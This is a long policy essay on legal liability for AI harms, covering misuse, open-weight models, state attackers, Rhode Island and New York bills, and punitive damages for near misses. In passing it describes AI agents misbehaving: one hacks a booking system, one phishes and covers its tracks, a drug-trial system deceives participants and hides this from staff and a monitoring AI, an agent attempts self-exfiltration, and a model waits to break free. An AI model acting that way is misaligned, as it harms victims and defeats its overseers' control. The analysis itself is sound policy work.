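Shavell gives a numerical example in which a rule does better than liability when companies bear too little of the expected harm. Each of many companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The regulator can't tell them apart, so the best it can do is order all of them to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone works better than this order if each company has $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, and so bears about 59% of the expected harm on average. The order works better if each has $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, which lowers the average share to about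 42%.

Those percentages depend on the numbers Shavell chose, so they shouldn't serve as a threshold for AI. A regulator who knew less than the one in his example would write a worse order, and liability might then work better even at a lower share. Still, the pandemic's 0.5% is so far below 42% that liability is very unlikely to be the better method.

A legislator can also combine liability with regulation. Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, the published version of the model, that using both is generally best. In his example, when the companies have $70,000, the best policy is liability plus a compulsory minimum of $76 in safety spending, which is lower than the regulator would set without liability. Companies that could do a lot of harm spend more than the minimum because they fear a lawsuit. When the companies have only $60,000,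 the minimum has to go back up to $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no company spends more than it must. A modest legal minimum plus liability might also suit hacks by misaligned agents. For engineered pandemics, the rule would have to be nearly as strict as if liability didn't exist.

### "Nobody left to sue"

Nobody could sue over a catastrophe that caused human extinction or the collapse of the legal system, and people often argue from this that liability can't deal with misalignment. Weil, who favours liability, accepts that such lawsuits would be impossible. This is one reason he proposes punitive damages for near misses, after which courts would still be able to award them.

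The argument is right about a takeover but wrong about misalignment in general, since a victim such as Hugging Face can still sue. In a smaller case that Axios describes, an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. That person could sue too, but a place in a fitness class isn't worth a lawsuit.

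These small acts could matter even to someone who fears a takeover, if the same precautions help against both. Trout argues that reducing lesser catastrophes should also reduce existential ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. But the correlation might be weak. Weil warns that an AI system with a better understanding of its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to break free. Such a system would cause no small harms, so its developer would have no lawsuits to learn from.

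Liability can also fail to deter misuse, which the argument leaves out. Weil told Filan that compensation can fail because nobody survives to sue, because the courts have stopped working, or because no company or insurer could pay the damages. All three can happen whether or not anyone intended the harm. The pandemic in the table is misuse, and liability fails there almost as badly as it does for a takeover, though the reason is a lack of money, not of courts. If an AI-enabled coup removed independent judges, s would be zero even if no AI was misaligned.

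Someone who rejects liability for takeovers should therefore also reject it as the main safeguard against engineered pandemics and AI-enabled coups. If they accept liability for fraud, they should not reject it for a $50 million hack just because nobody ordered the hack.

### Why the developer's own death is not enough

AI developers would die too if their system destroyed the world, so perhaps they already have the strongest possible reason to be careful and a zero in the formula is harmless. Filan raised a version of this objection with Weil, saying that such outcomes are also quite bad for the companies.

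Weil answered that such risks are orders of magnitude less bad for the company than for the world. He imagined a project with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion, so the company's expected gain is $50 billion. Filan mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that figure, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them costs $80 billion, which is more than the expected gain even without counting future generations. But for each person at the company, a one-in-a-million chance of dying costs only $10. If 5,000 people work there, the risk to their own lives costs $50,000 in total, compared with the expected gain of $50 billion.

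Developers' fear of death is a much stronger deterrent if the risk is large. Filan observed that many people put the chance of doom from AI development as a whole above 10%. Few people would accept a 10% chance of dying for any amount of money, so a developer who believed this about its own next model would probably not release it. If the risk is that large and a developer goes ahead anyway, it probably doesn't believe in the risk. Weil conceded the point, and named Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as someone who didn't really believe in existential risk. Neither self-preservation nor the threat of a lawsuit would do much to restrain a company led by such a person. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, which would bring in a more cautious party.

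Developers would also survive many of the catastrophes that liability fails to deter. If a pandemic killed eight million people, about one in a thousand, an executive at average risk would have a 99.9% chance of surviving. His company would go bankrupt, but if he owned shares, he would normally lose only their value.

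## Whom to hold liable when people misuse AI

When someone misuses an AI model to cause harm, the victims might sue that person, the company that built a product on the model, or the company that trained it. A policy designer who mainly fears bad actors has to decide which of these parties should pay.

### The case for the richest company in the chain

In 2024 the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave an economic answer, using the example of a school shooting. The law could hold the shooter, the shop that sold the gun, or the gun's manufacturer liable.

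He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining cost nothing, it wouldn't matter whom the law held liable, because the people involved would divide the cost by contract in whatever way worked best. If the shop had to pay for shootings, it could refuse to sell a gun to anyone without insurance against committing a crime with it. Insurers would charge risky buyers more and might turn away people with criminal records. Dangerous buyers would then face the cost of the risk they pose, even though the law held the shop liable.

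Bargaining fails if the law makes the shooter pay, because most school shooters are judgment-proof, meaning they own too little to pay damages. Compulsory insurance for gun owners wouldn't solve this, since someone planning a murder can ignore the requirement and steal a gun. The shop would owe nothing, so it would have no reason to guard its guns better than other shops guard their laptops.

Erdil concludes that when people can use a product to do far more harm than they could pay for, the law should hold liable whoever is most likely to be able to pay damages. In practice this is the largest company involved in making the product, which can still pass the cost on by contract where that works. When users can pay for the harm they do, liability should fall on whoever can most easily reduce the risk, usually the user. On this view, a landlord who forges a tenant's signature with a chatbot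 should pay for the harm himself, but the developer should pay if a teenager uses a model to shut down a power station.

Erdil concedes that the rule favours big companies. A large developer spreads the risk over more customers, so a single judgment is less likely to ruin it. Small developers could buy insurance, but arranging it would cost them more in proportion. He therefore expects the industry to become more concentrated. That should trouble anyone who fears AI-enabled coups, since a would-be dictator would have fewer companies to win over.

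The size of the harm is also an incomplete guide to liability, because wrongdoers can avoid paying by hiding as well as by being poor. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview with Weil, the host Nathan Labenz described cloning the voices of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Taylor Swift on several commercial platforms. He had the fake Swift phone people and ask for donations to food banks. A real swindler might take only a few hundred dollars from each victim and could easily repay it, but he may live abroad, where no victim will find him. Labenz would therefore hold the calling company responsible. Anyone designing liability rules on Erdil's approach should ask whether victims could reach the user, not only whether the user could pay.

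Erdil also thinks people disagree about AI liability mostly because they disagree about how much harm AI could do. Those who expect small harms want to hold users liable and spare the companies, while those who expect large harms want the companies to pay. He would have both sides debate the size of the risk before the details of bills. He accepts that a threat to billions of lives might need other regulation.

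### Should manufacturers pay for all misuse?

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, would go further than Erdil and make manufacturers pay for most misuse of widely sold products, even when the harm is small.

Wentworth begins with ordinary mistakes. Pilots of an American bomber kept retracting the landing gear while landing, because its lever sat beside an identical one for the wing flaps. Blaming the pilots achieved little, but attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. Wentworth reasons that among many thousands of users, some will always be careless and others malicious, whatever the penalties, so only the designer can reduce accidents and misuse overall.

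Wentworth adds that liability is not a ban. If a product does more good than harm, its maker can pay for the harm and charge customers a little more. As historical evidence, he cites workplace injuries in the nineteenth century, when American workers mostly bore the cost themselves. When the law moved the cost to employers, they fitted guards to their machines and made workers use them, and the accident rate fell. If AI companies had to pay for the harm done by *deepfakes* (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), he expects prices would rise at first, and the companies would later find ways to license celebrities' faces, shut out the worst users and make their models harder to trick.

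Wentworth's critics reply that malice differs from carelessness. Redesigning a cockpit lever once spares every pilot from having to be constantly careful. But a user can avoid malice simply by not committing the crime, while the designer faces an intelligent opponent who studies each safeguard and looks for a way around it. Sometimes the victim can prevent the harm most easily, since locking up an heirloom is easier than designing a backpack that can't carry stolen goods. One critic also noticed that the workers' compensation system, Wentworth's best evidence, makes an exception for wilful misconduct, so that evidence is about accidents.

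The critics are right about the evidence, but a swindler who could easily refrain from fraud may still commit it. Wentworth responds that the manufacturer should pay the victims and then be allowed to sue the wrongdoer. The manufacturer would bear only the damages that the wrongdoer couldn't pay, which makes Wentworth's position close to Erdil's.

The two sides tested the idea on the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hijackers used Boeing's aircraft to kill about 3,000 people. If Boeing had been liable for $150,000 a death, it would have owed roughly half a billion dollars. At $12.5 million a death, it would have owed $37.5 billion, about what the company was worth at the time. So a single crime could ruin a manufacturer whose products do far more good than harm. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every misuse, because the harm a malicious person can do has no natural limit.

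### When a criminal breaks the chain

If a victim of misuse sues the developer, the developer will blame the criminal. American courts used to be fairly quick to treat a third party's crime as an *intervening cause*, an event that breaks the chain of responsibility. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to hold that misuse breaks the chain only if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

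Foreseeability matters because it separates a developer who ignored a known danger from one who was unlucky. AI companies will find it hard to argue that serious misuse was unforeseeable, since many of them have publicly warned of it. If a court accepts that the misuse was foreseeable, a jury then decides whether the developer took adequate care.

Foreseeability is a flexible concept, however. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Judges can also rule that the defendant owed no duty. A car dealer can easily foresee that some customers will drive badly, but Ramakrishnan cites a leading summary of American law according to which dealers need not even check that their customers have driving licences.

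Courts have divided most sharply over guns. Some have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or too hard for courts to manage. In a 1985 case, Oregon's Supreme Court refused to treat a gun maker's business as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger came from improper use. Congress gave gun makers broad protection with some exceptions in 2005, and in 2019 Connecticut's Supreme Court let families of people killed at Sandy Hook school sue a rifle maker over its advertising. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI in a similar way. A developer's liability for the same crime might then range from nothing to millions of dollars, depending on the state.

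Lawsuits over two mass shootings are now testing the law on chatbots. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers and others, including 30 new ones about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The province of British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If the province can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack.

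The other shooting took place at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Victims' families and survivors amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too.

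Companies that avoid studying their models' risks for fear of lawsuits may also avoid monitoring conversations, so that they can say they didn't know. Courts could remove this advantage by treating the failure to monitor as carelessness in its own right. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer should at least face possible liability if it failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of a suicidal user's distress. The same reasoning would apply to a user who repeatedly describes plans for a massacre.

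### Benefits the developer is not paid for

Legislators could avoid arguments about negligence by making developers strictly liable for misuse, whether or not they took care. Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a mistake. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, although it only provided an excellent teacher. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that its developer can't foresee most abuses or easily insure against them.

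His main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model enables, while the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a model has a feature that finds security flaws in software. Companies that use it to repair their systems gain $100 million, of which they pay the developer $20 million. Criminals use the same feature to do $40 million of damage, and no safeguard would stop them without making the feature much less useful. The feature leaves society $60 million better off. But under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million by offering it, and so would withdraw it.

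In this example, the lost benefit is protection against crime. Ramakrishnan expects that many models will soon be able to help hackers, whatever any single developer does. Releasing another one might then help defenders more than attackers, though he calls AI's effect on the balance between them an open question.

An English judge answered such worries in 1880 by saying that if the profits from a dangerous machine won't cover the damage it does, its owner should stop using it. But that test is unfair when the owner receives too little of the machine's benefit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, some of which liability has probably driven off the market. He also expects strict liability to distort many small decisions. A model that tells people how much of a common medicine is safe will occasionally help someone take an overdose. A developer that had to pay damages each time would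 train the model to refuse such questions far more often than is good for its users.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied to an earlier version of this concern. He argued that governments should use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward developers for benefits they aren't paid for, and still make them pay for the risks. Excusing developers from liability is a poorly aimed subsidy, because the most dangerous companies gain the most from it. Strict liability also motivates developers to look for new safety measures, whereas under negligence they need only adopt well-established ones. And it is easier to apply, since no jury has to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

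Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change the decision about a particular feature. In the example above, a $50 million research grant would make the developer richer, but the developer would still save $20 million by withdrawing the feature. Only a payment tied to that feature would help. The government would have to design thousands of such payments, and he doubts that it could or soon will. His argument seems right for misuse, where the same answer to the same question may help both a nurse and a poisoner.

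Weil largely accepts the point for misuse. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that when a capability has both good and bad uses, its benefits and risks can be hard to separate. He would hold the developer strictly liable for misuse if the activity's risks to outsiders exceed its benefits to them, and liable only for negligence if the benefits are greater. The security feature above would fall under negligence. A model that stood out mainly for its ability to design new pathogens would probably fall under strict liability.

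Ramakrishnan objects even to this narrower kind of strict liability because, in his view, risk increases gradually. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own is clearly dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, should count as dangerous too. He thinks a negligence standard can reflect this by requiring more caution and a stronger justification as the danger grows.

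Whether he is right depends on what courts would ask. In a negligence case about a road accident, Weil observes, a court asks whether the driver was careful, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether the driver should have chosen a smaller car. He expects courts to be equally narrow with AI and ask only whether the developer skipped an available precaution, leaving aside whether it should have released the model at all. If they do, a developer that took every known precaution would not be liable in negligence for harm from a model that was still dangerous. A legislature could change that without imposing strict liability, by specifying in statute that reasonable care includes the decision to release.

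The dispute also shows that Erdil's claim about the debate is only partly true. Weil and Ramakrishnan both take catastrophic risk seriously, but they disagree about liability because they differ over benefits and what courts can manage. Weil has argued that liability has the advantage of not requiring society to agree first on how big the risks are. But for misuse, his own test requires someone to estimate those risks before deciding which rule applies.

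### Open-weight models

The bargaining Erdil relies on works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can charge risky customers more and settle by contract who pays for what. Once the developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run, it can do neither. It often doesn't know who the users are, and they can cheaply remove its safeguards.

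Wentworth's assurance that liability is not a ban is therefore much weaker here. A company that gives its model away has no price to raise, so it can't charge careful users extra to cover the harm criminals do. Asked about free software, Wentworth said that volunteers could use a limited liability company to protect themselves. But such a company might own nothing, and victims would again face a defendant who can't pay. A rich developer such as Meta could pay, but it earns nothing directly from a free download, so strict liability would give it a strong reason to stop releasing its weights.

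Society might lose a good deal if liability stopped developers from releasing model weights. Outside researchers usually need the weights to study how a model works internally, and open models weaken the market power of a few large companies. Weil finds it plausible that developers should always be liable for the misuse of open-weight models, because their safeguards do so little to prevent it, but he says this depends on how valuable openness is.

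Several companies are often involved between the original developer and the criminal. One company may publish a model, a second may retrain it to imitate voices and a third may connect it to the telephone network. If the model is closed, Weil would let the victim sue any of the companies and leave them to divide the damages, mostly by contract. If it is open, the companies may have no contract with each other, so a court would have to decide whose step added the danger. He suggests asking whether a company contributed something distinctive or only a part that anyone could have bought elsewhere. If ten similar voice models were already free to download, the company that connected one to the telephone network probably added more of the risk.

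Lawsuits can't address some of the harm from openly releasing AI models. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. He contrasts this with a case in which Chinese developers learn from the published model and start to catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its rushed system hurts somebody. Meta would have contributed to that injury, but no court would make it pay. Weil sees this as a reason for some direct regulation of open models.

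Liability is also hard to enforce across national borders. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that even if a foreign developer is liable, American victims may be unable to collect damages if the developer owns little in the United States. A strict American rule could then burden American open models while criminals downloaded foreign ones. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would sign one.

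### When the attacker is a state

A government can usually pay for the harm it does, so Erdil's concern about judgment-proof users doesn't apply. But victims can rarely sue it. Even where they can, Weil expects liability to have little effect, because officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones.

Victims might sue the company whose model the government used. The threat of a negligence suit over stolen weights could motivate a company to fix ordinary weaknesses, such as giving too many employees access to the weights. But Weil doubts that AI companies can keep out a determined state, however much they might owe. Strict liability might deter a company from training a model that would be so dangerous in the wrong hands, but it wouldn't help the company protect an existing one. For the most capable models, Weil suggests security rules and direct help from government cybersecurity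 experts.

A state that trains its own model doesn't need to steal one, and its victims may have no private company to sue. Against such an attacker, policymakers have to rely on defences, such as vaccines and secure computer networks, and on whatever diplomacy or military deterrence can achieve.

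## What liability can do about misaligned AI

If the main threat is misaligned AI, harm may occur without any person having done anything wrong. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user wouldn't notice. If liability works against misalignment at all, it should work here, because the courts still function, the harm is modest and the developer has money, but the victims might still get nothing.

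### Where negligence may fall short

To win a negligence claim, victims have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken but didn't. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so there may be no such precaution. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law is ineffective against behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". The developer could have kept the model off the market, but Weil doesn't expect courts to question the decision to release it.

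Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 British case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play on a ground without substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Judges refuse to ask whether a car journey was worth the danger, because society accepts the risks of ordinary driving, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would be as tolerant of a company that released a model despite a significant risk that it would steal. He looked for AI developers who had defended themselves by calling their model's misbehaviour impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

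His precedents are most convincing where the seller knew about the danger. A developer that releases a model after tests showed it stealing is in much the same position as the drug company. It is harder to blame a developer for the release if thorough tests found nothing.

The victims also have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their loss. If the developer skipped a month of testing, for example, they must show that the extra month would have revealed the phishing. Weil argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, that the opacity of AI models makes this hard to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 American case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard after nobody had seen him for over five hours. Nobody could prove that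 a search would have saved the sailor, but the court awarded full damages.

Negligence therefore probably covers more misaligned behaviour than Weil thinks. But a victim who has lost $5,000 to the phishing agent is unlikely to spend years litigating whether it covers their case.

### Making the developer pay when nobody intended the act

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would spare victims this search. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make the developer of a very large model strictly liable if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a sane adult did it. The rule would apply only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the act or could reasonably have anticipated it, so it would cover the phishing agent.

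Many wrongs, such as fraud, require a particular state of mind. If a jury would infer from a human's actions that the person meant to deceive, the bill would require it to presume the same of an AI agent that acted that way. The developer could offer evidence against the presumption, but it couldn't argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

The developer wouldn't be strictly liable if the model had met the standard that applies to humans who do the same job, or if it merely wasn't capable enough. For example, if doctors expect a model to find tumours too small for any radiologist to see and it misses one, the patient couldn't claim under the bill, because a human who missed the tumour wouldn't have been negligent. The bill comes close to singling out misalignment, since it leaves both incompetence and misuse to other law. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, described the target as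 a system that "misbehaves and does something harmful that the user never intended" (What's Up Newp, 2025).

The 2025 bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, and their derivatives, and it protected only people who weren't using the model. As the public learns that AI agents sometimes break rules, developers could also avoid strict liability more easily by arguing that the user should have anticipated the violation.

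The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) fixed this problem, so a user who knew of the risk but took reasonable care would no longer relieve the developer of liability. However, the new bill dropped the size threshold, so a student who trained a small model would face the same rule as OpenAI. It also turned the two defences into complete ones that would block ordinary negligence claims too. A developer that had tested its model carelessly would escape liability as long as the model had behaved as well as a human in the same job, which would leave some victims worse off than under existing law. The defences apply to a "covered model", a term that the 2026 text no longer defines.

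Rhode Island has passed neither bill. A committee held the 2025 Senate version for further study (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025), and the 2026 bill failed along with several other AI proposals (Castro, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI*, 2026). New York Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a bill with nearly the same wording as Rhode Island's first bill (New York State Assembly, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The New York bill was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

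The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has published a model bill that would apply strict liability only to very large harms. Under *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the developer would pay if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill does not distinguish between misuse and misalignment. It could work well for harms between $1 billion and the most the developer can pay.

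Above that level, strict liability loses more of its deterrent effect than negligence does, and it can even favour the more dangerous of two releases. In Ramakrishnan's example, one release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. A developer that couldn't pay for either disaster has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing it might help convince a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and the company's lawyers could use that argument to persuade its managers.

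### Helping victims prove their case

California has made a smaller change. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the website Humanoid Liability. A developer therefore can't argue that its own agent broke the chain of responsibility, as an independent criminal would. But AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, so the developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, and the phishing victim still has to identify a precaution it should have taken.

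Ramakrishnan proposes helping victims at this point. If they showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, their case would go to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow this inference for accidents that normally happen only through carelessness, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Many American states have a similar rule for products that malfunction.

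He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could combine. A model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. Phishing meets both definitions. Under a bolder version of the rule, the developer would have to prove it was not negligent.

The rule matters partly because expert witnesses may be hard to find. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or need their permission to study the models. The rule could give victims less reason to uncover how a company made its decisions, though Ramakrishnan expects them to keep investigating because proof of serious wrongdoing raises the damages. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, claims that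 OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of safety researchers.

The malfunction rule wouldn't be enough for people who had lost only money, since negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan therefore also proposes that courts recognise a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what the criminal law or the law of intentional wrongs forbids people to do.

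| Rule | What the victim of a misaligned agent must show, besides causation | Can a careful developer avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care | Yes |
| AB 316 | The same, but the developer can't blame the agent's autonomy | Yes |
| Malfunction rule | The agent behaved in a clearly flawed way | Yes, if it persuades the jury |
| Rhode Island's 2025 bill | A human who did this would have committed a wrong, and no user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated it | Only if one of the two defences applies |

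The Rhode Island approach gives developers the stronger incentive to prevent harms they can easily pay for, because they gain from inventing precautions that no jury would have demanded. The malfunction rule is easier to introduce, since judges could adopt it without waiting for a legislature.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No court could collect the damages for a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes making developers pay earlier, after near misses, which are incidents that did compensable harm but could easily have become catastrophes. A court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

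Weil describes an AI system that recruits people for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in total compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. Weil has also suggested that legislators divert part of such awards into a fund for AI safety.

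A developer deciding whether to deploy the system would feel the whole $2 billion only if a near miss, and defeat in court, were certain. If a near miss is merely possible, each one has to cost more:

**damages per near miss = chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe ÷ chance of a near miss**

The table applies this to an invented catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Chance of a near miss | Damages needed per near miss |
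|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion |

A developer with $20 billion could pay $10 billion in damages, so it would have as much financial reason to avoid the catastrophe as society has. If the damages were $100 billion, it couldn't pay them in full, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

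Weil's proposal would still help a good deal in that second case. Without it, the developer would expect to pay at most $2 million for the risk of catastrophe (a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 billion). The threat of losing everything after a near miss adds an expected $200 million. That is only a fifth of the expected loss to society, but a hundred times the incentive from compensation alone.

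Damages quickly become too large to collect once they account for the risk of human extinction. Weil gave Filan the example of a deployment that might kill a million people (a probability of 0.01%) or wipe out humanity (0.0001%). At the $10 million per life that regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. A jury that accepted those probabilities would bankrupt most developers after a single incident.

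### Whether near misses would come first

The table's last row shows how much liability's deterrent effect depends on near misses being common. Weil accepts that developers may still take too much risk if they are confident that a near miss is very unlikely. Elsewhere, he says that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with more likely small ones. He sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare, and the 2026 hacks show that some AI agents fail in public before they can do irreparable harm.

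Near misses could become rarer as the danger grows. Weil suggests that the system in the drug trial might have revealed its misalignment because its goals were narrow, its plans were short-term or it understood its situation poorly. More capable systems may have none of these limits and may wait for a better opportunity to act.

A near miss also gives nobody grounds to sue. If an agent tries to copy itself out of a company's data centre and an engineer stops it in time, the company has learned something alarming about its model, but nobody outside the company has been injured.

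### Whether the same precautions would prevent the catastrophe

A developer can avoid near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might respond to the phishing case by blocking outgoing email, even though the model would deceive people just as readily by other means. Suppose this cut the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 but left the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If courts still awarded $10 billion for each near miss, the developer's expected payment would fall from $100 million to $10 million.

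Weil told Filan that a court should award larger damages the more that costly measures against the particular harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. In the phishing case, damages would be large if the best remedy were to make the model honest, and small if an email filter were enough.

Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that closely linked harms may be hard to find. Every incident that a court excludes leaves fewer cases over which to spread the cost of the catastrophe, so the remaining awards have to be larger and the developer is less likely to be able to pay them.

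### Whether courts could estimate the odds

Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates, with wildly varying results. A company might then decide that spending on good lawyers is more likely to pay off than spending on safety research.

Weil replies that every policy against catastrophe rests on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. A regulator has to guess before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen how a particular system failed. The jury would hear experts from each side and decide what risk the people who deployed the system should have seen at the time. It wouldn't have to settle how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Juries already put a price on pain and suffering. Weil thinks their errors wouldn't matter much as long as they weren't biased in one direction, since developers respond to the average payment they expect.

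But even if juries' errors cancel out across awards, companies may still pay too little on average, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the right award against a company with $20 billion is $15 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $29 billion. The average award is correct, but the average payment is only $10.5 billion, because the company can't pay the last $9 billion of the larger award.

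The economist Robin Hanson's version of the idea avoids asking a jury for the odds. In 2023 he proposed "foom liability", after a slang word for an AI system that suddenly improves itself beyond anyone's control. The developer would be strictly liable and would owe

**(M + H) × F^N**

where H is the harm, M and F are numbers that legislators fix in advance, and N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Hanson's conditions are that the system

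- was improving itself,
- acted as an agent,
- had a wide range of tasks,
- deceived people intentionally,
- had greatly changed its values,
- fought its owners for control of itself,
- stole other people's property, or
- had owners who monitored it negligently.

Suppose the phishing agent did $9 million of harm, M is $1 million and F is 5. The agent meets at least four conditions (agency, a wide range of tasks, deception and theft), so the developer owes $10 million × 5⁴, or $6.25 billion. A fifth condition would raise this to about $31 billion.

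Under Hanson's formula, developers would know in advance which features will cost them money, which would answer part of Trout's complaint. However, whoever chose M and F would still have to guess how dangerous these features are. The formula also gives equal weight to performing a wide range of tasks, which any general-purpose model does, and fighting the system's owners.

### Whether the Constitution would allow it

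American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how large the awards can be. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The multiple in Weil's drug trial is 200. Under a limit of nine, the participants could receive $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion, and the $10 billion award in the table would be possible only after an incident that did more than $1.1 billion of harm.

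A second ruling, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), forbids juries to use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case. The damages Weil proposes are mostly for endangering people outside the case. A court might treat his proposal differently because that danger never became an injury, but defense lawyers would certainly cite the ruling.

Weil admits that these barriers are formidable. He points out that some precedents support high multiples, and that punitive damages exist partly to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. State courts or legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but neither can override a limit set by the federal Constitution. A statute would at least give developers fair warning, which is part of what due process protects. The assumption that courts could award these damages is the proposal's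 most likely to fail in the United States, though other countries could adopt the proposal without the same obstacle.

### Whether the threat would come in time

Van der Merwe and colleagues feared that court-made law would develop too slowly for AI. Weil agrees that it might, and wants legislators to announce the rules beforehand. He argues that companies change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay, so a rule can start to work before any case finishes. This is convincing as long as developers believe that a court will eventually enforce the rule. A developer that expects its next system to transform the economy within three years may not worry much about a judgment that is eight years away.

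The wait for a judgment may even make matters worse. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for. While it waits for the court to rule, it has little left to lose, so it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A developer worth $20 billion could react this way to a $100 billion claim, just after a near miss had shown that its systems were dangerous.

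### When liability discourages investigation

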